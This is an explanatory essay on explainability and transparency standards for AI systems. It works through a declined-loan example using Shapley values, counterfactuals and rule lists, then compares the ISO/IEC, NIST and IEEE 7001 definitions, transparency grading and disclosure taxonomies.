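# Explainability and transparency standards for AI systems: definitions, measures and the problem of black boxes

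## What makes a model a black box and what an explanation of it looks like

Explainability is the property of an AI system that lets a given group of people understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. This definition follows *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, though other official bodies word it differently. Explainability matters because banks, hospitals and courts now use AI systems in decisions about people. The core of such a system is a *model*, a mathematical function that turns an input (such as facts about a loan applicant) into an output (such as the predicted risk that the applicant will not repay). People often call the model a black box and ask for an explanation of what it did.

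A computer fits such a function to past cases; no engineer writes it by hand. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, give a small example in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They simulated the records of 50,000 credit customers. Each record held ten *features*, measurable properties such as the age of the customer's first credit product, and whether the customer defaulted within 18 months. One of their models was a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by *weights*, adds up the results and passes a transformed sum to the next layer. Training starts from arbitrary weights. The program predicts each customer's risk, compares the predictions with what happened, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the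 process.

That network had inner layers of 23, 35 and 15 units. A standard network of this shape with ten inputs has 1,649 learned numbers, which would fit on several sheets of paper, but someone who read them all would learn very little. Each weight in the second layer multiplies a mixture of all ten features and is used in the prediction for every customer. No single number stands for "pays late". Training selected these values because together they predict default well, and it did not require any of them to match an idea that a loan officer would recognise. The problem is worse in larger models. ISO/IEC note that a structure with millions of parameters (the learned numbers) does not usually represent its decision process intelligibly, and the largest language models have trillions.

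### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how a model reached its output. The first is secrecy. A lender, for example, may withhold its model to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming it. The second is a lack of technical literacy. Reading code is a specialist skill, so most of the people a program affects cannot understand it even if it is published. The third is the scale and nature of machine learning itself, which optimises over very many dimensions in a way that does not match human reasoning. Burrell's example is a neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person might look for a closed loop or a horizontal bar, but the network does not break the task into steps like these.

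Each source of opacity calls for a different remedy. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and education or expert help with illiteracy. Neither helps much when even an expert with full access cannot understand the model. In everyday speech, "black box" can mean either a secret model or an unreadable one, so ISO/IEC give the two conditions separate names. A *closed box* is a system from which an outsider can obtain only the outputs. A simple points table that a bank keeps secret is closed, even though it would be easy to understand if disclosed. An *opaque box* is a system whose decision process is unintelligible even on inspection. A neural network is opaque even if anyone can download it.

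Researchers disagree about how opaque neural networks are. Anthropic, an AI company that builds large language models, states on its research page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". A well-known obstacle is that some neurons seem to do unrelated jobs, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the research company Goodfire, argues that the field had misread such cases. It says that design faults in an early image network caused most of the confusion, and that ordinary improvements to the design make 99 to 100% of the neurons in the network's last layer easy to interpret.

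*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar move at Anthropic, from fully understanding the mechanisms of networks towards safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. These changes of priority do not refute Cammarata, who offers the essay as a working hypothesis. But even with a complete account of what each neuron represents, someone would still have to work out why thousands of them, acting together, led a model to reject a particular applicant.

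### A declined loan

Most explanations in use today describe only how the output depends on the input. An example from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows the main forms. A lender turns down an applicant because its model predicts too high a probability of default. To explain the denial, an analyst compares the applicant with a *reference*, a profile that the lender would approve. The two differ in four factors. The applicant has a short credit history, high utilisation (a large part of the available credit is already in use), a delinquency (a missed minimum payment) and several recent inquiries. A lender makes an inquiry when it asks a credit bureau for the file of someone who has applied for credit.

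Credit analysts usually measure such differences in *log-odds*. If p is the probability of default, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and one of 25% has about −1.1. Adding 3 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 20, whatever the starting odds.

In the example, delinquency adds 3 to the log-odds of default and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. Short history and high utilisation together add 4, but neither adds anything without the other. The applicant's log-odds are therefore 9.5 above the reference. Shanklin and colleagues set no starting level or cut-off. Nair and colleagues, in their own illustration, used a reference with a 1.6% risk (log-odds of −4.117) and denied anyone above 25%. With that reference, the applicant has log-odds of 5.383, which is a predicted risk of 99.5%.

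### Dividing up the score

*Feature attribution* gives each factor a number for its contribution to the output. The numbers for delinquency and inquiries are obvious. The 4 that history and utilisation produce jointly is harder to assign, because a method that assigned the full 4 to each would count it twice.

The usual solution is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a cooperative game. A factor's Shapley value is its average marginal effect over all orders of adding the factors. The analyst starts from the reference profile, switches the factors one at a time to the applicant's values, and records the change in log-odds at each switch. In the order history, utilisation, delinquency, inquiries, the changes are 0, 4, 3 and 2.5. If utilisation is switched before history, utilisation gets the 0 and history gets the 4. Four factors allow 24 orders,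 and history comes after utilisation in 12 of them, so its average is (12 × 4 + 12 × 0)/24 = 2. By symmetry, utilisation also gets 2. Delinquency gets 3 and inquiries get 2.5 in every order. The four values add up to the full change of 9.5.

The general formula does the same sum without listing the orders. For n factors, the share of factor k is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ],

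where S runs over every set of factors that leaves out k, |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the model's score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k. An exact calculation needs one run of the model for each combination of factors, 16 runs here and about a million for 20 factors, which Nair and colleagues still regard as tractable.

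The result depends on the choice of reference. Suppose the analyst picks another approved profile that differs from the old one only in having high utilisation. Its risk is still 1.6%, because utilisation adds nothing on its own. The applicant and the reference now have the same utilisation, so utilisation gets 0 and history gets the whole 4 in every order. Credit history moves from joint last place to first, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution rests on assumptions and that anyone who reports an attribution should also report its reference.

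### Counterfactuals, rules and written reasons

A *counterfactual explanation* is a statement of which change to the input would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for automated decisions, with the example of a person whom a lender turned down on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. The method requires no view of the model's interior. Someone only has to run the model on altered inputs and look for a small change that flips the decision. In the loan example, no change to a single factor is enough:

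| Change to the applicant's file | Log-odds | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.383 | 99.5% | Denied |
| Lower utilisation | 1.383 | 79.9% | Denied |
| No delinquency, no recent inquiries | −0.117 | 47.1% | Denied |
| Lower utilisation, no recent inquiries | −1.117 | 24.7% | Approved |
| Lower utilisation, no delinquency | −1.617 | 16.6% | Approved |

So one correct counterfactual is "With lower utilisation and no recent inquiries, you would have received the loan." A longer credit history would work as well as lower utilisation, since either change removes the combination of high utilisation and a short history. But an applicant can pay down a card this month, whereas a longer credit history takes time, so Wachter and colleagues suggest that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the single smallest change.

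A *rule list* describes the decision as a short series of conditions, applied in order: the first rule denies applicants with a short history and high utilisation, the second denies those with a delinquency and recent inquiries, and the third approves everyone else. These three rules reproduce the lender's decision for all 16 combinations of the four factors. They also show why the applicant needs two changes, because the file meets both conditions for denial. However, the rules don't show how close a file is to the cut-off. A file with only a delinquency passes at 24.7%, barely under the cut-off, but the rules treat it the same as a file with no adverse factors.

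Most applicants receive none of these and get a *written reason* instead. In the United States, a lender that turns someone down must send an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. If the lender picks the two factors with the largest Shapley shares, the notice will list delinquency and recent inquiries. As the table shows, an applicant who clears up both still has a risk of 47.1%, and the lender denies the loan again. Shanklin and colleagues point to another problem. If the credit bureau had misreported the utilisation figure, the notice would give this applicant no reason to check it.

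Putting shares into words requires other choices too. Analysts often merge related features before calculating the shares, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a share for revolving credit as a whole does not determine whether the notice should name high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

### One decision or the whole model

The Shapley shares and the counterfactual are *local* explanations because they concern a single prediction, while the rule list is *global* because it describes how the model treats applicants in general. Neither kind can replace the other. In a second network that Nair and colleagues trained on the same data, credit age was the most important feature overall. It was also the largest factor for one declined applicant, accounting for 59% of the gap from the reference, followed by inquiries at 36%. For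 another, late and missed payments accounted for 76% of the gap and credit age for 30% (the figures exceed 100% because other features slightly offset them). A letter to the second applicant based on the global ranking would have listed the wrong reason first.

A *post-hoc explanation* comes from analysing a model after training, while an *interpretable model* shows its decision process in its own structure. The three-line rule list could be either. If an analyst extracts it from a neural network, it is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong for applicants outside the 16 combinations, such as someone with middling utilisation. If the lender decides by the three rules alone, they always match the decisions because they are the decision process. The same is true of a plain points system. Because every feature has a fixed weight and no two features interact, a feature's contribution is its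 weight times the applicant's distance from the reference, with no need to average over orders.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues from this contrast that models should be built to be interpretable from the outset wherever the stakes are high. Doing so would remove the risk of an inaccurate summary of the model. However, *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for unifying explanation methods, cautions that even a transparent model does not automatically give the person who asked for an explanation what they need.

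### Who wants an explanation

An explanation has to suit its audience, since an applicant has no use for a list of 1,649 weights and a developer learns little from a two-line letter. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) divides the audience into developers, validators, operators and subjects. It warns against relying on job titles, because people with different titles often want the same thing from an explanation.

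Developers want to find faults in a model. If it raises its risk estimate only when a short credit history and high credit utilisation coincide, a developer would check whether the pattern holds in fresh repayment data or is an accident of the sample. The user of a system, such as a loan officer or a doctor, has to decide how far to rely on a particular output. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. An auditor would compare explanations across thousands of files for signs of unfair treatment. A regulator might check the reasons in a lender's notices against the factors that the lender's model scored.

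Wachter and colleagues list three aims of explanation for the affected person: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result. Counterfactuals suit the last aim best, but someone who suspects an error in their file needs to know every factor that counted. In practice, explanations seem to serve developers better than applicants. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a 2020 survey of organisations by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that explanations often stay inside the organisation, where staff use them for troubleshooting rather than showing them to users.

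## What standards mean by transparency, explainability and interpretability

Official definitions of explainability conflict. ISO and IEC define the term in *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), their standard for general AI vocabulary (ISO/IEC 22989), and define it differently in their 2025 specification on explainability (ISO/IEC TS 6254). In the United States, organisations can also use *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

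| Term | ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) | NIST (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information about the system | Same as in 2022 | The extent to which information about the system and its outputs is available to people who interact with it. Answers "what happened" |
| Explainability | The system expresses the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand | The system enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for its behaviour | A representation of the mechanisms by which the system operates. Answers "how" |
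| Interpretability | No separate clause | *Intrinsic interpretability*: the model's structure or content holds its decision process in an intelligible way | The meaning of the output in light of the system's purpose. Answers "why" |

Only the explainability entry in the TS 6254 column comes from the published specification. The others follow ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft, and the final wording may differ.

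ISO/IEC's two definitions of explainability set different tests. The 2022 wording requires an explanation, because the system has to express the important factors. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, uses the same definition and adds that the explanation should answer "why" without arguing that the decision was the best one. For example, a lender that names a delinquency as a reason for denying credit need not defend its policy on delinquencies.

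The 2025 wording requires only that the audience can comprehend the reasons. A three-line rule list meets this test if a loan officer can read it and see why it rejected an application, even if nobody has written an explanation. The draft calls the officer's understanding an *interpretation*. It counts as "reasons" both those that drove the decision and those that would merely have been sufficient for it. The 2025 wording also replaces "humans" with "a given human audience", so anyone applying the definition must first name the audience.

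### Where the definitions conflict

The definitions conflict most clearly over the word "why". ISO/IEC's 2022 standard treats "why" as the question that explainability answers, whereas NIST assigns "why" to interpretability and "how" to explainability. In the case of the declined loan, the "what" is that the model predicted a very high risk of default and the lender denied the application. The "how" is that the four adverse factors in the file raised the log-odds of default. The "why" is that the file resembled those of past customers who had defaulted, and the lender had built the model to detect that resemblance.

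Suppose the lender writes to the applicant and names the delinquency and the inquiries. The letter provides explainability under ISO/IEC's 2022 definition because it gives the important factors. NIST also recommends describing why a system made a particular prediction, but as a remedy for poor interpretability. "How" and "why" are also hard to separate for a trained model, because a credit model has only the steps of a decision, without the motive a person may have behind them. Any further answer to "why" has to come from the training data or from the people who chose the model's purpose.

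The definitions of transparency differ too. ISO/IEC's definition requires that someone communicate the information, while NIST's covers only how far it is available. An unread technical document on a lender's website is available, but the lender has probably not communicated it to anyone. NIST narrows the gap by adding that *meaningful* transparency gives people information suited to their role or knowledge. NIST is revising the framework, partly because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which the three definitions mention.

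In the introduction to TS 6254, ISO/IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. People discuss the same methods under the names explainability, interpretability and sometimes transparency. ISO/IEC therefore use "explainability" as an umbrella term, so that a company can use the guidance whichever word its regulator prefers. Other bodies have not adopted this vocabulary. ETSI, a European standards organisation, used "explicability" in the title of its March 2025 specification. *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, concludes that the cluster of related terms frustrates and confuses policymaking.

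An umbrella term may hide a disagreement about substance. The AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* records a January 2023 meeting to advise the drafters of TS 6254, where participants proposed two definitions of explainability. The policy definition was the ability to give stakeholders concise, accessible, sufficient and useful information beyond the system's results, which could include documents about the development process or even basic training in algorithms for non-specialists. The algorithmic definition was a system's ability to "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior" in a timely manner. ISO/IEC published a single definition, which omits the word "correctly".

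### Two meanings of "black box"

ISO/IEC's draft lists "black box" as a synonym both for *closed box*, under the label "access", and for *opaque box*, under the label "explainability". A box is opaque if it lacks intrinsic interpretability, which requires that a person can understand what the model's structure contains as well as gain access to it. Since access and intelligibility are separate matters, all four combinations occur:

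| | Intelligible on inspection | Unintelligible on inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Open to inspection | A published points table | A large network that anyone can download |
| Outputs only | A secret points table | A large network behind a company's interface |

In this vocabulary a model can be both opaque and explainable. If an analyst computes Shapley shares for a neural network and turns them into a letter that the applicant understands, the system is explainable because the applicant can understand reasons for its behaviour, even though the network's structure remains unintelligible. A vendor who advertises an "explainable" system has therefore not promised an interpretable model, and the buyer has to ask separately how the explanations are produced.

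The definition of intrinsic interpretability requires the decision process to be intelligible but, unlike the 2025 definition of explainability, does not specify an audience. ISO/IEC also do not specify how large a model can be before it no longer qualifies. A decision tree with forty branches may be clear to a credit analyst but useless to an applicant, and the draft contains no rule for deciding whether such a tree is opaque.

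### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a more precise account of what it means to understand a model. It separates transparency, meaning that people can understand how the model works, from explanations produced after training. ISO/IEC and NIST use "transparency" for information that reaches people, whereas Lipton uses it for a property of the model itself. A model that nobody can follow therefore lacks transparency in Lipton's sense, however much its owner discloses.

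Lipton divides this kind of transparency into three properties. *Simulatability* applies to the whole model, and requires that a person can work through every step from input to output in a reasonable time. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) compares this to thinking along with the system. Its example is an early warning system for students, where the user could trace by hand how much weight a student's knowledge of physics had. *Decomposability* applies to the parts, and requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an explainable meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training procedure. Standard methods of fitting a simple linear model can be proven to reach the best available solution, but there is generally no such guarantee for a deep neural network.

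The small credit network from Wells Fargo shows why "reasonable time" matters. One prediction takes 1,575 multiplications. Someone who needed ten seconds for each would take almost four and a half hours, not counting the additions. They would then have the network's prediction for one customer, but still wouldn't know what any of the inner units stood for. The network is therefore barely simulatable and not decomposable. The three-line rule list, in contrast, takes seconds to apply, and each of its conditions is an ordinary fact about a credit file.

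Lipton uses these distinctions to question the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model only multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, but nobody can simulate one with ten thousand features in their head. If engineers have also built the features from complicated mixtures of the original data, the weights no longer have a clear meaning and the model is not decomposable either. A compact neural network with a few recognisable inputs might be easier to follow.

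ISO/IEC's draft defines simulatability separately, as people's ability to apply a model's criteria mentally and obtain the output. In the 2023 workshop's online discussion, one contributor wanted to apply a similar test to interpretability itself, counting a model as interpretable only if experts could fairly easily predict its output. Adam Leon Smith, who was involved in the drafting, replied that other experts would probably find cases where this test failed, because being able to understand an explanation differs from being able to anticipate a prediction. For example, a doctor may understand the reasons for a diagnosis without having been able to guess it.

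### Krishnan's case against interpretability

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that the black box problem is as real or as important as most people suppose. Krishnan argues, in part, that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so they do little to help solve the problems that led people to ask for interpretability. The official definitions give this argument some support. ISO/IEC use "intelligible" to define intrinsic interpretability and "comprehend" to define explainability, but their list of terms defines neither word.

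Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of Science at Sea*, are more hopeful. They argue that philosophers of science can help clarify interpretability because computer scientists define it in terms of understanding and explanation, which philosophers of science have long studied. Parts of the idea can also be made exact. To measure simulatability, for example, a researcher can give people a model and a time limit and count how often they reach the correct output.

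Krishnan's other argument holds even if interpretability is better defined. Interpretability is a means to other ends, such as checking that a model's outputs are justified or finding out whether it discriminates, and people can often pursue those ends directly. A regulator who suspects discrimination can compare approval and error rates between groups without examining the model's weights. A declined applicant who wants to know whether a wrong utilisation figure affected the decision needs more than group statistics, but the lender can answer by running the model again with the corrected figure. The applicant's need for an answer about the model's behaviour does not imply that the model must be interpretable.

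### Audience, context and goal

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) gives the most elaborate recent definition, which includes the user's needs. The paper compares four earlier definitions from research on software requirements and combines them. It defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of a matter, in a given context and with a given goal. That "someone" represents a target group and has the background knowledge and abilities typical of it. A system is explainable if it has the means to produce such information.

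Leue and colleagues say only that an explanation "contributes" to understanding. This is a weaker requirement than in an earlier definition by Köhl and colleagues, under which an explanation had to make any representative of the group understand the matter in the relevant respect. Leue and colleagues regard explaining as an exchange that may take several steps, in which a single message is rarely enough.

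They also allow the explaining system and the explained system to be different, and illustrate this with a coffee machine. Bob tries several times to order a coffee and gives up. Later, an app on his phone shows that the order failed because the machine was still being cleaned. The app is the explaining system and the machine is the explained system, and each operates in its own context. The example also shows why the goal of an explanation matters, since the message satisfies Bob's curiosity but comes too late to help him decide whether to wait.

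Leue and colleagues then propose a stricter version, in which the information must be provably correct and must measurably improve understanding. The case for it is thinner, resting on a qualitative analysis and two invented traffic scenarios, one of which involves an ambulance driver who needs a reliable route through a junction. Requiring proof suits systems that engineers build from a specification, because an explanation can be proved correct against that specification. Nobody writes one for a trained network's decision process. An exact Shapley share might still qualify, since it follows from the weights by arithmetic, but a sentence such as "your late payments were the main problem" depends on the choice of reference profile.

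Including correctness in the definition of an explanation also makes "false explanation" a contradiction in terms, yet people need a name for what a lender has sent when its letter gives the wrong reasons. It seems better to define an explanation first and then ask separately whether it is correct.

### Three hard cases

Three variations on the declined loan show how far the definitions diverge. In the first, the lender uses a network with hundreds of billions of weights and publishes all of them. In the second, it uses a five-line rule and keeps the rule secret. In the third, it sends the applicant a correct list of Shapley shares in log-odds, but the applicant has never heard of log-odds. The applicant is the audience in each case, and the lender provides nothing else.

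| Definition | Published giant network | Secret five-line rule | Correct list that the applicant cannot follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency (ISO/IEC) | Depends on what is "appropriate" | Depends on what is "appropriate" | Depends on what is "appropriate" |
| Transparency (NIST) | Yes, to a large extent | No | Yes, to some extent |
| Explainability (ISO/IEC 2022) | No | No | Depends on which humans |
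| Explainability (ISO/IEC 2025) | No | No | No |
| Explainability (NIST) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intrinsic interpretability (ISO/IEC draft) | No | Yes | Depends on the model |
| Simulatability (Lipton) | No | Yes | Depends on the model |
| Explanation (Leue and colleagues) | No | No | No |

On a literal reading of NIST's definition, publishing the giant network's weights makes it explainable, because the weights are a complete representation of its mechanism. NIST surely did not intend this, since it recommends descriptions that suit the user's role, knowledge and skill, but that recommendation is advice about managing risk and is not part of the definition. Doshi-Velez and colleagues take the contrary view in a passage that *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) reproduces in its glossary. They say an explanation should show how certain factors led to the outcome in a specific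 situation. It does not require knowing how bits flow through the system, just as people can explain themselves without tracing the signals between their neurons.

Publishing the weights can still help the applicant. The model would no longer be a closed box, so a consumer group with enough computing power could run the applicant's file with lower utilisation and see how the prediction changed. If the group also knew the lender's cut-off, it could tell the applicant whether the decision would have been different. The explanation would then come from the group rather than the lender, which the definition from Leue and colleagues permits.

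The secret rule shows the difference between definitions that describe the model and definitions that describe what people receive, because the rule is fully interpretable but the applicant is never told what it is. ISO/IEC's definition of transparency is the hardest to apply here, because a lender could disclose its data sources and error rates, withhold the rule as confidential, and still claim to have communicated the appropriate information. ISO/IEC give examples of what may be appropriate and warn that some disclosures can violate confidentiality, but they leave others to decide what is appropriate.

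Under the ISO/IEC draft's terms, the unreadable list counts as an explanation even though the system is not explainable to the applicant. The draft defines an explanation as the expression of a reason in a way that "humans can understand", and a credit analyst can understand the list. Leue and colleagues would not call it an explanation for the applicant, because it contributes nothing to the applicant's understanding. The difference would matter under a rule that obliged lenders to "provide an explanation", because a lender who supplied the list could argue that it had complied on ISO/IEC's wording.

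### Whether one definition can serve

Transparency is the easiest of the three terms to define without specifying an audience. If it means only disclosure, an inspector can check what an organisation has published against a list of required items. Simulatability can also be given a fixed test if someone specifies the reader's training and the time allowed.

Explainability cannot be defined without reference to an audience. The list of Shapley shares explains the decision to a credit analyst but not to the applicant, although the list and the model are the same for both. A definition that leaves out the audience must either omit comprehension, as NIST's does, or leave open whose comprehension counts, as ISO/IEC's did in 2022. The 2025 wording is clearly better than both.

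The 2025 definition does not go far enough, because the same person can want an explanation for different purposes. Suppose the applicant fully understands a letter that names the delinquency and the recent inquiries. By the 2025 definition, the system seems explainable to them. Yet the lender would still deny someone who cleared up both problems. The letter is adequate if the applicant wants to know the two largest factors, but misleading if they want to be approved next time. ISO/IEC recognise in their overview that explanations serve different objectives, such as finding the cause of an incorrect decision, but the definition does not mention a purpose.

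A shared definition can therefore only be a template that leaves the audience, situation and purpose to be specified. Vendors might choose these to suit themselves. A company could choose its own engineers as the audience and debugging as the purpose, then sell the product to hospitals as explainable. The body that imposes the requirement should therefore specify them instead. A regulator might require lenders to tell declined applicants, in words most of them understand, which changes would have led to approval. A rule this specific does not need the word "explainable", which supports Krishnan's argument.

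## How standards grade and document transparency

An inspector can apply a definition of transparency only if someone turns it into a test. IEEE (2022), an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, tried to do this in IEEE 7001-2021, its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The standard lists five audiences, and a system gets a separate grade for each. The standard covers robots as well as software such as chatbots, diagnostic tools and systems that recommend loans.

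*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains how a June 2020 draft of the standard grades transparency. Alan Winfield chaired the group that wrote the standard. The published version has the same five audiences and number of levels, according to *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, an overview from IEEE SA, IEEE's standards arm.

### Five audiences and five levels

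The audiences are users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each audience, a system receives a level from 0, meaning no transparency, up to 5. In abbreviated form, the draft's levels for robots look like this for two of the audiences:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
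| 2 | The manual takes the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log records sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs, with the date and time |
| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if ...?" | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
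| 5 | Not defined | Investigators also receive tools for visualising the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets the requirements of all lower levels. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer may offer a simulation instead of a written manual.

For the general public, level 1 requires a system to identify itself as a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. For certifiers, the lowest level requires documents showing how the manufacturer tested the system. Higher levels may require a simulation of the system, or the source code and everything else needed to repeat the tests. The levels for lawyers concern the company more than the machine. Level 1 requires certified quality management, level 2 an assessment of ethical risks, level 3 ethical governance processes, and level 4 complete audit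 trails for all of these.

The assessor gives each level a yes or no by checking whether the manual, the log or the "why" function is demonstrably there. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time would already have or could easily add. It made the higher levels progressively harder, and a few required techniques that researchers were still developing.

The scheme fits robots better than lending. For users, level 3 resembles the written reason in a lender's letter, and level 4 resembles a counterfactual question such as "What would you decide if I paid down my card?" But the user of a credit model is arguably the loan officer. Unless the assessor also counts the declined applicant as a user, the applicant is most like a bystander, and the levels for bystanders cover warnings and data collection, not reasons for decisions.

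A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a robot whose only transparency measure is a user manual would pass. Winfield and colleagues accept that a bare claim of compliance would mislead people. They want manufacturers to report results for all five audiences and to choose target levels after an ethical risk assessment, since a car's autopilot needs more scrutiny than a music recommender.

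### A vacuum cleaner for hospitals

IEEE 7001 uses a *System Transparency Specification* to set the levels that a planned product should reach, and a *System Transparency Assessment* to record the levels that an existing product has reached. To illustrate the specification, Winfield and colleagues invent nextVac, a company that makes domestic robot vacuum cleaners and wants to sell a new model to hospitals and care homes.

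After site visits, nextVac specifies transparency levels 1 and 2 for users: a full manual and an interactive online guide. It decides against the "why" and "what if" functions because the robot has only a few behaviours and will indicate them with lights and sounds. The company must also justify each higher level it omits, which Winfield and colleagues regard as a benefit of writing a specification.

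The example stops there, before anyone has built the robot. The last two columns below continue it with an imagined assessment of a prototype:

| Audience | Level specified | Level found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | None |
| General public | 1 and 2 | 1 | Nothing on the robot shows where its sensors are |
| Certifiers | 3 | 3 | None |
| Accident investigators | 3 | 2 | The log has nextVac's own format and omits high-level decisions |
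| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | 4 | None |

A few markings on the casing would close the gap for the public, but the gap for investigators matters more. Suppose a patient trips over the robot in a corridor. The level 2 log shows that a sensor registered something ahead and that the wheels kept turning, but not whether the software failed to recognise an obstacle or recognised one and decided to drive past. A level 3 log would contain that decision, but the reason for it would appear only at level 4. nextVac's specification excludes level 4 on the grounds that the robot is simple and does not learn.

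In 2021 nextVac could not easily have closed this gap. Level 3 requires the log to follow an existing standard, and Winfield and colleagues note that none yet existed for robots in general, so on a strict reading the company had no way to meet the specification.

One example of an assessment is that of RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes and an online chatbot. An earlier study of its ethical risks had found that the toy kept no log, which would make an accident almost impossible to investigate. The assessment rates its transparency to investigators at level 2, but only on the assumption that its maker has since added a recorder.

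### A list of things to disclose

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792, 2025) lists the items of information that an organisation might disclose, rather than assigning grades. It describes what each item means and who might want it. The items fall under four headings: the context of the system, the system as a whole, the model inside it, and the datasets.

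The credit network that Nair and colleagues trained at Wells Fargo is one example. Its technical details below are real, but the entries on context and the system describe a hypothetical bank that has put it to use.

| Part of the taxonomy | Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Consumer needs | Declined applicants need the main reasons and a way to correct errors in their credit file |
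| System | Intended purposes | To predict whether a credit customer will default within 18 months |
| System | Precluded uses | Loans to businesses |
| System | Access to internal elements | The bank's auditors can inspect the weights, but applicants cannot |
| Model | Type of technology used | Neural network with inner layers of 23, 35 and 15 units |
| Model | Features extracted from input data | Ten, including the age of the customer's first credit product |
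| Dataset | Data provenance | 50,000 simulated customer records |
| Dataset | Data biases and limitations | Real borrowers may behave differently from simulated ones |

A buyer would learn from the two dataset entries that the model has never been given data on a real borrower. That is probably the most important fact about the model, and no list of Shapley shares would reveal it. Other items cover labour practices, carbon footprint, computing costs and comparisons with alternative systems.

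A declined applicant would get little from the completed form, however, because the taxonomy describes a system in general and has no heading for the reasons behind an individual decision. The standard also leaves much of the choice to others, since it is meant to help organisations identify what their audiences need and to serve as a basis for more specific standards. An organisation could fill in every item with one vague sentence, and the taxonomy has no scale for rating those answers as poor.

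### NIST's four principles

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), covers explanations of individual decisions. The first principle, *Explanation*, requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. *Meaningful* requires that the intended recipients understand the explanation. *Explanation Accuracy* requires that the explanation correctly reflect how the system produced the output. *Knowledge Limits* requires the system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its answer.

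The separation is useful because a system can satisfy one principle and violate the next. Four imaginary lenders show how:

| Meets | Fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Meaningful | The lender sends correct shares in log-odds to an applicant who has never heard of log-odds |
| Meaningful | Explanation Accuracy | A clear letter blames low income, but income is not among the model's features |
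| Explanation Accuracy | Knowledge Limits | The lender correctly reports how the model scored a business, although the model learned only from private customers |
| Knowledge Limits | Explanation | The system passes unfamiliar files to a loan officer, but never gives reasons for the files it scores itself |

The second and third principles depend on the first, because an explanation has to exist before it can be meaningful or accurate. The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a false and unreadable explanation would satisfy it.

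Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. If a credit bureau misreports an applicant's credit utilisation, the lender may reject a good customer and still describe the model's calculation correctly.

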